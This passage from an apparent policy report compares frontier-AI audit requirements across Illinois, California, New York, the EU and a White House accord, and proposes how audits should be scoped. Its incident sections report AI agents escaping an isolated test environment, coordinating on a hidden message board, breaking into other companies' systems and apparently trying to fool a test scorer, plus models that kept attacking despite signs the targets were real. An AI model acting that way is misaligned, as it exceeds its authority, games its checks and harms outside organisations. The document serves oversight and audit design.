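
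### What Illinois requires

Three states have frontier safety laws, but only Illinois requires outside audits. Its law, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days from the date it first qualifies. The definition of that term matches California's.

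The auditor's criteria come from section 10 of the act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework on ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, internal governance, and the risks of using models inside the company. Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and to send the state emergency agency summaries of internal risks, normally every three months. It prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

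The law lists the topics a developer's framework must cover, and the developer decides what to say about each. The list is fairly complete, so a developer can't pass by promising to test for biological weapons and nothing else. But section 10 only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so anything measurable has to come from the developer's own wording. For example, a developer could meet the first item, on using national and international standards, by explaining that it reviews them once a year and adopts the parts it finds helpful.

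The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A framework could therefore ignore discrimination and privacy and still be complete for this audit.

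The required audit covers only section 10 of the act, so it leaves out some of the developer's other duties, such as the section 15 requirement to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The auditor would assess incidents mainly against the framework's commitments on handling them. A company with a well-run incident team could therefore get a clean audit even if it reported an incident to the state late.

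The law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so a developer could hire an auditor in December 2028 and receive the report in 2029. It also doesn't specify what period the audit must cover or whether it should resemble a Type 1 or a Type 2 report. The first audits may have to cover a short period, because the framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day.

### What California and New York require

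California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can penalise those that don't. The law does not require an outside audit. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but that approach can involve them very little.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three states' laws as versions of one template. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the annual audit as the significant step beyond the other two laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A company that operates in all three states will probably write one framework for all of them, and the Illinois auditor will check it.

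In September 2026, California passed two more laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, an auditor with the right expertise can apply for a voluntary state credential as an independent verification organization. According to Mondaq, an audit under this law would be relevant to a lawsuit over harm from a model but would not decide it, which gives developers some reason to get one anyway. The state must also find ways to reuse earlier work, such as a SOC 2 report or an assessment against ISO/IEC 42001, after checking what that work leaves out.

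From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone in California to register with the state before conducting an AI audit that the law covers. The registry should open in 2027, although Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline.

Governor Gavin Newsom then signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the deadlines. By May 1, 2027, the state must publish what an auditor has to demonstrate to earn the voluntary credential. The order also calls for recommendations, developed with national experts and due by November 16, 2026, on several stronger measures, including a government-verified "kill switch", outside verifiers inside the laboratories, and independent verification of frontier companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order only asks for advice on these measures, so a California developer can still lawfully go without an audit.

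### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

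Companies that sign the chapter agree to test these models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too. A company can do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

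Europe's outside tests differ from the Illinois audit in both timing and subject. They are tied to model releases rather than a yearly schedule, so a company might need none in a year when it releases nothing new and four rounds in a year when it releases four very different models. The evaluators study the model and do not have to give an opinion on whether the company kept its promises. The company itself reviews, at least once a year, whether it followed its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. European rules therefore require a more direct assessment of adequacy than Illinois does, but the developer makes that assessment.

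### Federal proposals

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The auditor would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

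This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, because a developer with a lax framework could follow it fully and still fail. But someone has to decide what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. If the developer decides, the bill has the same weakness as a self-set framework. If each auditor decides, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and developers would learn to hire the more lenient one. The remaining option, which ARI wants, is for the law or a regulator to define the level. Without a definition, an accountant would have good reason to call the criterion unsuitable.

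Khan describes the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint, where several provisions rely on the term "severe risk" but the blueprint never defines it. Khan compares this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies have to report.

A federal law could also replace the state ones. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress adopt the common parts of the state laws and then override those laws. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the federal tests and assessors were ready, the state rules would disappear with nothing working in their place. Under ARI's plan, states could still set stricter rules. Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead, but only if the state has designated that rule and it requires independent audits at least as strict. The White House accord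 probably wouldn't qualify, since it isn't binding and doesn't cover incident reporting.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company has internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.
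2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that broke its public promise.

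Some of the four layers are easier to audit against than others. An auditor could easily check whether a company has a board committee and whether the committee has met. It is harder to judge whether controls are "robust", and Cato asks which agency or document would decide that. The external auditor's main question is whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. A filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests would be working as intended if it let the other half through.

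The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't establish testing methods or require the results to be published. But companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the document leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law later.

Officials and the companies met again on December 3 and agreed on dates. CNA (2026), citing the White House statement, reports that by December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies will announce a process for putting in place the controls that monitor their models. They committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance with the accord by then.

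The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the minimum standards. That could be useful if the companies let them comment on drafts, because they could spot commitments that nobody can check while there is still time to change them. But an auditor that helped write the standards would later be judging its own work. The word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own minimum, so all six could report success after meeting different standards.

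CNA quotes the statement as having the auditor monitor "model safety", which means watching what a model does from day to day. The accord itself gives the auditor the narrower job of assessing controls, which means checking that the company would notice and respond if the model did something wrong. The companies would need to specify in each auditor's contract which job it has, because the two call for different evidence and probably different people.

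### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must have an outside audit | What the company is judged against | How often | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Section 10 of the act, including the company's own framework | Every year | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if later |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | The state enforces the company's own framework | No audit | In force since January 1, 2026 |
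| California SB 813 | Nobody | Standards still in development | Voluntary | Criteria for credentials due May 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Controls needed to comply with state law | When a company commissions one | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
| California Order N-9-26 | Nobody | Asks for advice on verifying frameworks and reports | No audit | Recommendations due November 16, 2026 |
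| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | The state enforces the company's own framework | No audit | January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest AI companies | Whether safety protocols are rigorous enough | Depends on the final law | Not yet law |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, but signatories agree to outside model tests | The systemic risks of each model | By model, with exceptions | AI Act duties began August 2, 2025 |
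| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Whether controls work as intended | No interval fixed | Auditor by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |

An auditor who takes one of the accord jobs in December 2026 will have no government definition of adequate safety. The company's published framework is the most practical starting point. The auditor could go through it sentence by sentence, keep the commitments that pass the four tests, ask the company to rewrite the vague ones, and list in the report any the company refuses to rewrite. If very few commitments remain, the auditor could decline to give an opinion on safety and offer agreed-upon procedures instead.

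## Deciding which parts of the company are examined

If a developer promises in its safety framework to monitor its most capable models for dangerous behaviour, an auditor checking that promise has to know which models it covers, on which computers, and between which dates. These details form the scope boundary, the stated limit of what the auditor examines. If the boundary included only the public chatbot, a company could pass the audit while running a stronger model unmonitored in its research department.

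The scope of a SOC 2 audit is usually a service that the company provides to customers. This works for billing software, because a hospital that rents the software cares about that product and is unlikely to be hurt by what the supplier's programmers try out on their own machines.

An AI developer's riskiest model may be one it never sells. It may be a research prototype or a model too dangerous to release, and staff may run it for months without the filters that customers get. In July 2026, agents running mainly on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. An auditor doing a conventional SOC 2 audit scoped to ChatGPT would have had no reason to look at that model.

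### Drawing the boundary

Legal entities are a sensible starting point because they determine whose records the auditor can request. One company in a group may train the models while another owns the data centre. OpenAI says its board-level safety committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an audit limited to the company that trains the models could leave out the people who oversee it.

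The auditor then needs a list of models, including checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may also have previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and weights running in a customer's own data centre. Since the developer writes the list, the auditor should check it against another source, such as records of computer use. If thousands of chips ran for three weeks in March and no model on the list explains that use, the list is incomplete. Even an honest developer can leave a model off the list by mistake. After the July intrusion, OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the model's family. They then found another checkpoint still running and shut it down on July 29.

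An audit needs to list training and evaluation environments separately, because they often have different safeguards from the public product. It also needs to list internal use separately, because an employee's coding agent may have permission to change the company's own software, which no customer's chatbot has. Gomez and colleagues find that current outside assurance largely leaves out the risks of using frontier models internally before release.

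For public products, the auditor has to record the whole configuration, including filters, tools and system prompts (standing instructions to the model), because these can greatly change how the model behaves. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during a test can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but an auditor can learn little from the product's good results about how the same model would behave in a research environment.

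Contractors may host a developer's model weights, supply its training data or run dangerous tests. If an audit allowed carve-outs for contractors, as SOC 2 does, the developer could exclude the place where its model is least restricted.

The audit should also cover everyone who can approve a release, stop a training run or overrule a safety team, including boards, committees and on-call engineers.

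The last choice is which period to examine. The warning signs at OpenAI began in May and the intrusion came in July. An audit of the first half of the year would have covered most of the warnings but missed the damage, and one that started on July 1 would have missed most of the warnings.

An invented scope statement might read:

> "This audit covers Example AI and its subsidiaries from January 1 to December 31. It covers every model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, released or not, and every environment in which those models ran, including evaluation contractors' environments. It also covers the board's safety committee and all staff with authority to stop a run. It excludes two models in government data centres because the auditor lacked security clearance."

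The final sentence is as useful as the rest because it lets readers see what was left out and judge whether the reason is good enough.

### The case for examining the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that the company as a whole is the most important unit to audit. Their main reason is to avoid the abstraction error, which is judging a whole company by one part.

An auditor can examine every part and still misjudge the risk, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model may refuse an obviously harmful request in a chat but carry out the same job when software splits it into fifty innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe. An auditor who looked only at the model would underestimate the risk in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

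To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. They also propose four categories of risk and compare how far existing rules cover them:

| Risk | Examples | Developers' own policies | California and New York laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud | Partly | Partly | Fully |
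| Unintended system behaviour | An agent deletes critical files or resists human control | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Theft of weights or customers' data, sabotage | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence on a chatbot, help with self-harm | Partly | Not covered | Partly |

"Fully" here only means that the text addresses the subject, and a company can have a complete security policy and poor security.

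To check their list of four categories, Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They found that the categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or did no very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list has no obvious gap, but a database of reported incidents is a poor guide to harms that nobody has noticed or that haven't happened yet. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, because these are hard to trace to one company's actions.

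The categories help in deciding which optional modules an audit should have, but they overlap, so they don't divide a company neatly among specialists. The July intrusion, for example, began as unintended behaviour and became a security breach at two companies.

### What a wide boundary costs

The obvious objection is expense. Gomez and colleagues compare internal reviews of the model, the systems around it, and governance. They rate a review that combines all three as the most expensive, because it needs many kinds of specialist. If only careful developers pay for a combined review, they give their less careful competitors an advantage.

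Delay is a fairly weak objection to reviewing a developer's governance as well as its models. Gomez and colleagues rate model reviews as the most disruptive, because they can hold up a release and their results go out of date quickly. They rate governance reviews as the least disruptive and combined reviews in between, because the auditor can schedule parts of a combined review away from releases. These ratings are judgements, but they suggest that a developer that already accepts outside model tests would not lose much more time by also letting an auditor read its committee minutes.

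Confidentiality is harder to deal with. An auditor examining a whole company would learn about its unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses, and the auditor's records would be valuable to a thief. Developers could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site, though this makes it harder for the rest of the team to check those members' work.

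A broad audit also risks spreading expertise too thin, because few firms understand biology, data centre security and boardroom politics equally well. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, which is sensible as long as the lead auditor remains responsible for the overall conclusion. Otherwise, each specialist could find their own part acceptable while nobody examined how the parts fit together.

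Nobody could examine an entire developer in as much detail as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July intrusion. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they spent six days at OpenAI studying mostly one week of events. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Even so, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they thought were often unreliable.

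In practice, an auditor would probably survey the whole company broadly, examine a few parts closely, and name those parts in the report. Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to concentrate on one area if the auditor relates the findings to the company as a whole.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards that could have hidden the models' abilities.

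The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

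OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The service failed on July 4. Security staff rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7, although the leaders handling the incident had not understood what the message board meant. By July 8 agents were reaching the internet again. OpenAI did not link its models to the intrusion until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

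Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings before the breach. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in its technical report, dated the same day.

Both the isolation and the process for passing warnings upwards failed. OpenAI had a third control, automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests.

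The outside investigation also shows how a boundary limits a conclusion. Redwood Research, which took part, says OpenAI set the dates as June 26 to July 13. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as July 7, which is when nearly all the data begins.) Those dates excluded the warnings in May and the agents' break-in to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on July 19. The decision of June 27 fell within the dates, but none of the seven agreed questions concerned how OpenAI's staff had responded. The investigators also agreed not to assess the safeguards or OpenAI's planned fixes. They state these limits openly, and their account of the agents' behaviour is valuable, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's incident response now works.

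### Breaches during tests with a contractor

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs, the earliest from April, had led to unauthorised access at three organisations.

Anthropic had been working with Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the July review. Two of the models continued despite signs that their targets were real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped, and it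 has promised to check its vendors more rigorously.

Meta disclosed a breach in early August. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* reports that Meta also blamed a mistaken configuration by Irregular. Irregular confirmed the cause, according to Paganini (2026) in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person who said the model had made changes inside the other company's systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta with questions about containment, monitoring and how the company authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

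Google's case is known mainly from the press. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google had confirmed that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also connects Irregular with OpenAI. But OpenAI says the Hugging Face intrusion started in its own research environment, so a mistake at Irregular doesn't explain that one. Irregular told Semafor that no issues remain open.

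### What three kinds of audit would have covered

A product-only audit examines the product customers use, with its normal safeguards. A model-only audit tests what a model can do and tends to do. The table shows whether each audit would have included the control that failed.

| Incident | Control that failed | Product-only | Model-only | Organisation-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation, monitoring and escalation in the research environment | No | No | Yes |
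| Anthropic | Checks on internet access and test logs | No | No | Anthropic's checks, yes; Irregular's set-up, only if the audit includes contractors |
| Meta | Checks on internet access | No | No | As for Anthropic |
| Google | Containment during a test run by Irregular | No | No | As for Anthropic |

A model-only audit might still have shown how persistently OpenAI's unreleased model looked for ways to cheat, if the audit had included that model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. An auditor could have examined the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol and found it well behaved, because that version has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

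The contractor cases show that even an "organisation-wide" audit can be too narrow if it covers only the company's own staff. They also suggest that SOC 2's usual boundary could work well for a contractor like Irregular, which sells a service to several developers, just as a billing company sells one to many hospitals. One auditor could examine Irregular's test environments, and all of its customers could read the report. The criteria would need to cover containing a model as well as keeping intruders out.

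### Whether the auditor would have noticed

Including a control in the audit's scope only gives the auditor a chance to find a problem with it. The auditor still has to choose the right test, run it at the right time, and recognise a bad result.

Whether an auditor would have found Anthropic's incidents would have depended largely on the test. An auditor who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six harmful ones, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. Trying to open an outside website from the test machines would have been much quicker, and would probably have exposed the mistake if the auditor had tried the right machines. Anthropic's own review began on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, but its staff knew by then what they were looking for.

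The flaws in OpenAI's isolation would have been much harder to find. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. An auditor might have read the test results, agreed with them, and approved the control.

The auditor could have spotted the gap in monitoring more easily, by comparing a list of test runs with a list of monitored runs. But the auditor could have reported the gap as a failure only if the criteria required monitoring during tests. OpenAI introduced that requirement for its more capable models after the intrusion. An audit that ended in April would also have come before the first message-board post, and possibly before OpenAI started training the model.

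OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so detecting it is not a fair test of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. Staff would also have had to decide how to respond to the alert. Two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's responders investigated a real alert about the same kind of test, and the run continued. To judge whether the new monitoring is likely to stop anything, an auditor would need records of what staff did after each earlier alert.

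## Dividing the audit into a required baseline and optional modules

Even an audit of a whole company doesn't have to cover every subject. For example, a test of how easily strangers could retrain a model is important for developers that publish their model weights, but unnecessary for those that never do. An audit standard can therefore require a baseline of criteria for every developer and group the rest into modules that apply only to some.

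A SOC 2 audit has a required baseline and optional categories, and the company chooses which optional categories to include. This works tolerably for billing software, because a hospital that cares about privacy can refuse to buy from a supplier whose audit left privacy out. But many of the people a frontier model could hurt are not the developer's customers, so they can't protect themselves by refusing to buy. An audit of a frontier developer therefore needs triggers, which are facts about the developer or its models that make a module compulsory.

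### Published proposals

Brundage and colleagues propose a baseline for how thorough an audit should be, but don't list what every audit must examine. They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels for frontier AI generally, and the next level up for the companies closest to the state of the art. They also want extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, which would work much like triggers.

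The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, sorts its guidance by role, with separate audit guidelines for companies that build models. These cover model governance, training data, secure development and the management of models over their lifetime. They leave out criteria meant for companies that only use AI, but they are the same for all model builders, whatever their models can do.

ARI's plan for federal minimum standards makes five risk areas mandatory for every large developer. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, has mandatory and optional requirements, though it doesn't apply to frontier developers as companies.

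The design below is meant to combine a fixed baseline for frontier developers with modules that become compulsory when specified conditions are met. No published standard appears to do this. The subjects it covers come mostly from ARI, Brundage and colleagues, and the state laws. The three sorting questions, the triggers and the placement of each subject are new, and no standard-setter has adopted or tested them.

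### Three questions for each criterion

The auditor starts with a list of criteria that are clear enough to test, and asks three questions about each one:

1. Does every frontier developer face the risk?
2. Do other conclusions in the report depend on it?
3. Would leaving it out mislead a reader, even if the report admitted the omission?

A criterion goes in the baseline if the answer to any of the three questions is "yes". If all three answers are "no", it goes in a module, and someone has to write a trigger for that module.

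A rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights belongs in the baseline, because every developer has weights that someone might steal. A rule that staff must record which version of a model they tested passes on the second question, because without that record an auditor can't tell whether last month's biology results apply to the model now on sale. A rule about testing published weights belongs in a module, because it fails all three questions at a company that publishes none.

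The last part of the third question stops the baseline from growing without limit, since almost any omission could mislead somebody. For most subjects, a sentence on the first page is enough, such as "This audit did not cover open-weight release." But if the auditors in a safety audit didn't check whether the company followed its own safety policy, the audit would mislead people even if the auditors disclosed the omission, because most readers would take that check to be the audit's purpose.

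Any new general-purpose model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon, so arguably every developer faces that risk and the whole subject belongs in the baseline. But then a developer with a fairly weak model would have to pay for a close examination of safeguards it may not need.

The best approach is probably to divide the subject between the baseline and a module. The baseline requires every developer to screen each new model for dangerous capabilities, and the module examines the safeguards on any model that the screening flags. The module should also apply if the developer skipped the screening or the result was unclear. Otherwise, a developer could easily avoid the module by not finding out whether its model has dangerous capabilities.

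### A candidate baseline

| Subject | Questions answered "yes" | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1 and 2 | A named person outside the project team can stop any training run |
| Model-weight and system security | 1 and 2 | Two people approve any copying of weights |
| Change control | 2 | Staff repeat the relevant safety tests after changing a model, its tools or its filters |
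| Incident response | 1 | Staff investigate serious alerts by a deadline and record what they decided |
| Adherence to the safety framework | 3 | The developer kept each testable promise that applied during the period |
| Capability screening | 2 | Staff test every new model for each capability that triggers a module |

Governance and security are in the baseline partly because the audit's other conclusions depend on them. A good filter against biological misuse offers less protection if a product manager can switch it off before a launch or a thief can steal the model.

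The hard part of change control is deciding which changes matter. A developer that adjusts its system prompts every week can't repeat every test each time. In July 2026, AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response has a useful list of changes that matter, including changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring, hosting and scale of use. AIUC generally prefers to reassess only the affected parts, as long as someone can demonstrate that the change didn't affect the rest. If a frontier developer gave an internal agent internet access, for example, this approach would mean reassessing the criteria on isolation and monitoring, but probably not the ones on board meetings.

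Incident response is the easiest subject to place in the required baseline. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so a developer can't plausibly claim that it doesn't need a response plan.

Dividing up the safety framework takes more care because its promises cover almost everything. Many of them apply only once a model crosses a threshold. The baseline can cover the promises that apply to every model, such as testing before release, and each module can cover those that take effect when its trigger is met. A developer whose models are all below the biological threshold can then skip the biological module, because it hasn't yet had to keep the promises that module covers.

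### Candidate modules and their triggers

| Module | Trigger | What the module adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Screening suggests that a model could substantially help a beginner, or the developer did not screen it | Tests of refusals and filters, and records of how staff deal with suspicious accounts |
| Cyber capability | Screening suggests that a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, or the developer did not screen it | Containment during tests, and rules on who can use a version with fewer safeguards |
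| Internal autonomous agents | Agents can change company software or reach outside systems without a person approving each action | Permissions, isolation, logs, and drills in stopping the agents |
| Automated AI research | Agents can start training runs or edit the code that trains a future model | Human review of those changes, and tests for hidden sabotage |
| Open-weight release | The developer has published weights or decided to publish them | Tests on copies that experts have retrained to remove the safeguards |
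| Harm to users | Members of the public can use a product built on the model | Discrimination, emotional dependence, self-harm and effects on children |

The trigger for an optional module should be something an auditor can look up, such as whether an AI agent's account has permission to start a training run. That permission is a system setting that the auditor can check in a minute. A trigger such as "AI does a large share of the research" would lead to disputes over what counts as research and how to measure the share, and Khan finds no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement. The permission is a cruder sign of danger than the share of research, but the developer will find it harder to dispute.

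Screening results are less clear-cut, because someone has to decide what score "suggests" that a model could help a beginner. A developer that sets its own cut-off can set it too high. The standard should set the cut-off, or at least let the auditor reject one that the developer can't justify.

For open-weight release, the trigger has to come before publication. If an auditor found a problem a month later, they could report it, but the developer couldn't take back the weights people had already downloaded.

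Other triggers may occur partway through the year. Suppose an auditor plans the work in January, when the developer's agents can only suggest code, and in June the developer lets them install it. The auditor should add the module in June. If there isn't time, the auditor should state in the report that the conclusion about internal systems covers only the period before the change. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have audit findings lapse automatically once the key assumptions behind them no longer hold.

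The auditor, not the developer, should decide whether a trigger is met. A developer that thinks a triggered module is irrelevant could still explain why in writing, as under ISO/IEC 27001, and the auditor could include that explanation and its own response in the report. Developers could also add modules voluntarily.

Most frontier developers probably already meet the trigger for the internal agents module, so it is in effect a baseline requirement for most of them. The main reason to keep it separate for now is that the criteria for agents are changing quickly, and it is easier to revise one module than the whole baseline.

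### How AIUC-1 divides its requirements

AIUC-1 is the closest working example of this structure for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The version of July 15, 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Active requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
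| Security | 10 | Keep agents from acting beyond their authority |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |

AIUC describes at least five of these as optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring outputs across risk categories, and letting users pause or stop the system. The scope of an audit also depends on the agent's capabilities, its architecture and where the customer uses it, so these factors work somewhat like triggers.

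Each requirement also separates "shoulds" from "mays". Under the requirement on tools, a company should restrict an agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its actions. The company may also have a person approve sensitive actions.

AIUC gives the example of a payment agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor would review the list of approved tools, the transaction limits and the records of past tool use. A separate test would then check whether the agent can be made to exceed its authority, and a report would record the result, any repairs and the remaining risk. The bank, rather than the assessor, would decide whether to accept that risk. This is a good pattern for a module because it gives the auditor both a document to review and a test to run for every criterion.

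AIUC's choice of optional controls suits ordinary business agents better than frontier research. AIUC-1 makes it optional to run an agent's code in an isolated environment, which is reasonable for an agent that only looks up parcel deliveries. But isolation is one of the controls that failed at OpenAI in July 2026, so a frontier standard would have to require it for internal agents. It should also require monitoring and the ability to stop an agent.

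### Testing, updates and what the certificate covers

The main advantage of AIUC-1 over SOC 2 is that it includes adversarial testing of the product. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, an independent auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC tries thousands of adversarial prompts on the agent before issuing a certificate. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter between annual audits. By comparison, METR received a clean SOC 2 opinion even though its list of controls didn't include a penetration test.

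An agent that fails 3 of 5,000 adversarial tests could pass or fail overall, depending on the threshold AIUC sets, and a reader also needs to know whether the three failures were rude replies or leaked bank details. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, is therefore a bit too simple when it says that a company either passes the thousands of adversarial tests or doesn't.

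AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to the podcast. In the first quarter of 2026, it merged two requirements into others and kept their old numbers on the list, marked as retired, so that people can still follow older reports. The criteria in SOC 2, by contrast, date from 2017.

An AIUC-1 certificate covers identified agents, along with the tools and permissions they use. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced a certificate for its "Field Agents", which isn't a judgement on everything Fieldguide does. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that a test of the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. Likewise, a certificate for a well-behaved agent is very weak evidence about how another company trained the underlying model or how well that company protects the weights.

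This limits what AIUC-1 can contribute on the most serious risks. Its two requirements under "Society" cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The main evidence for meeting them is the model developer's own test results, and blocking or monitoring dangerous requests is optional. A small firm that builds a scheduling assistant on someone else's model can't run its own biological weapons study, so it makes sense to let it rely on the developer's results. But a frontier developer seeking a certificate for its own agent could also meet the requirements with its own results. The modules on biology and cyber capability are therefore needed to check those results at the developer.

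### AIUC's conflicts of interest

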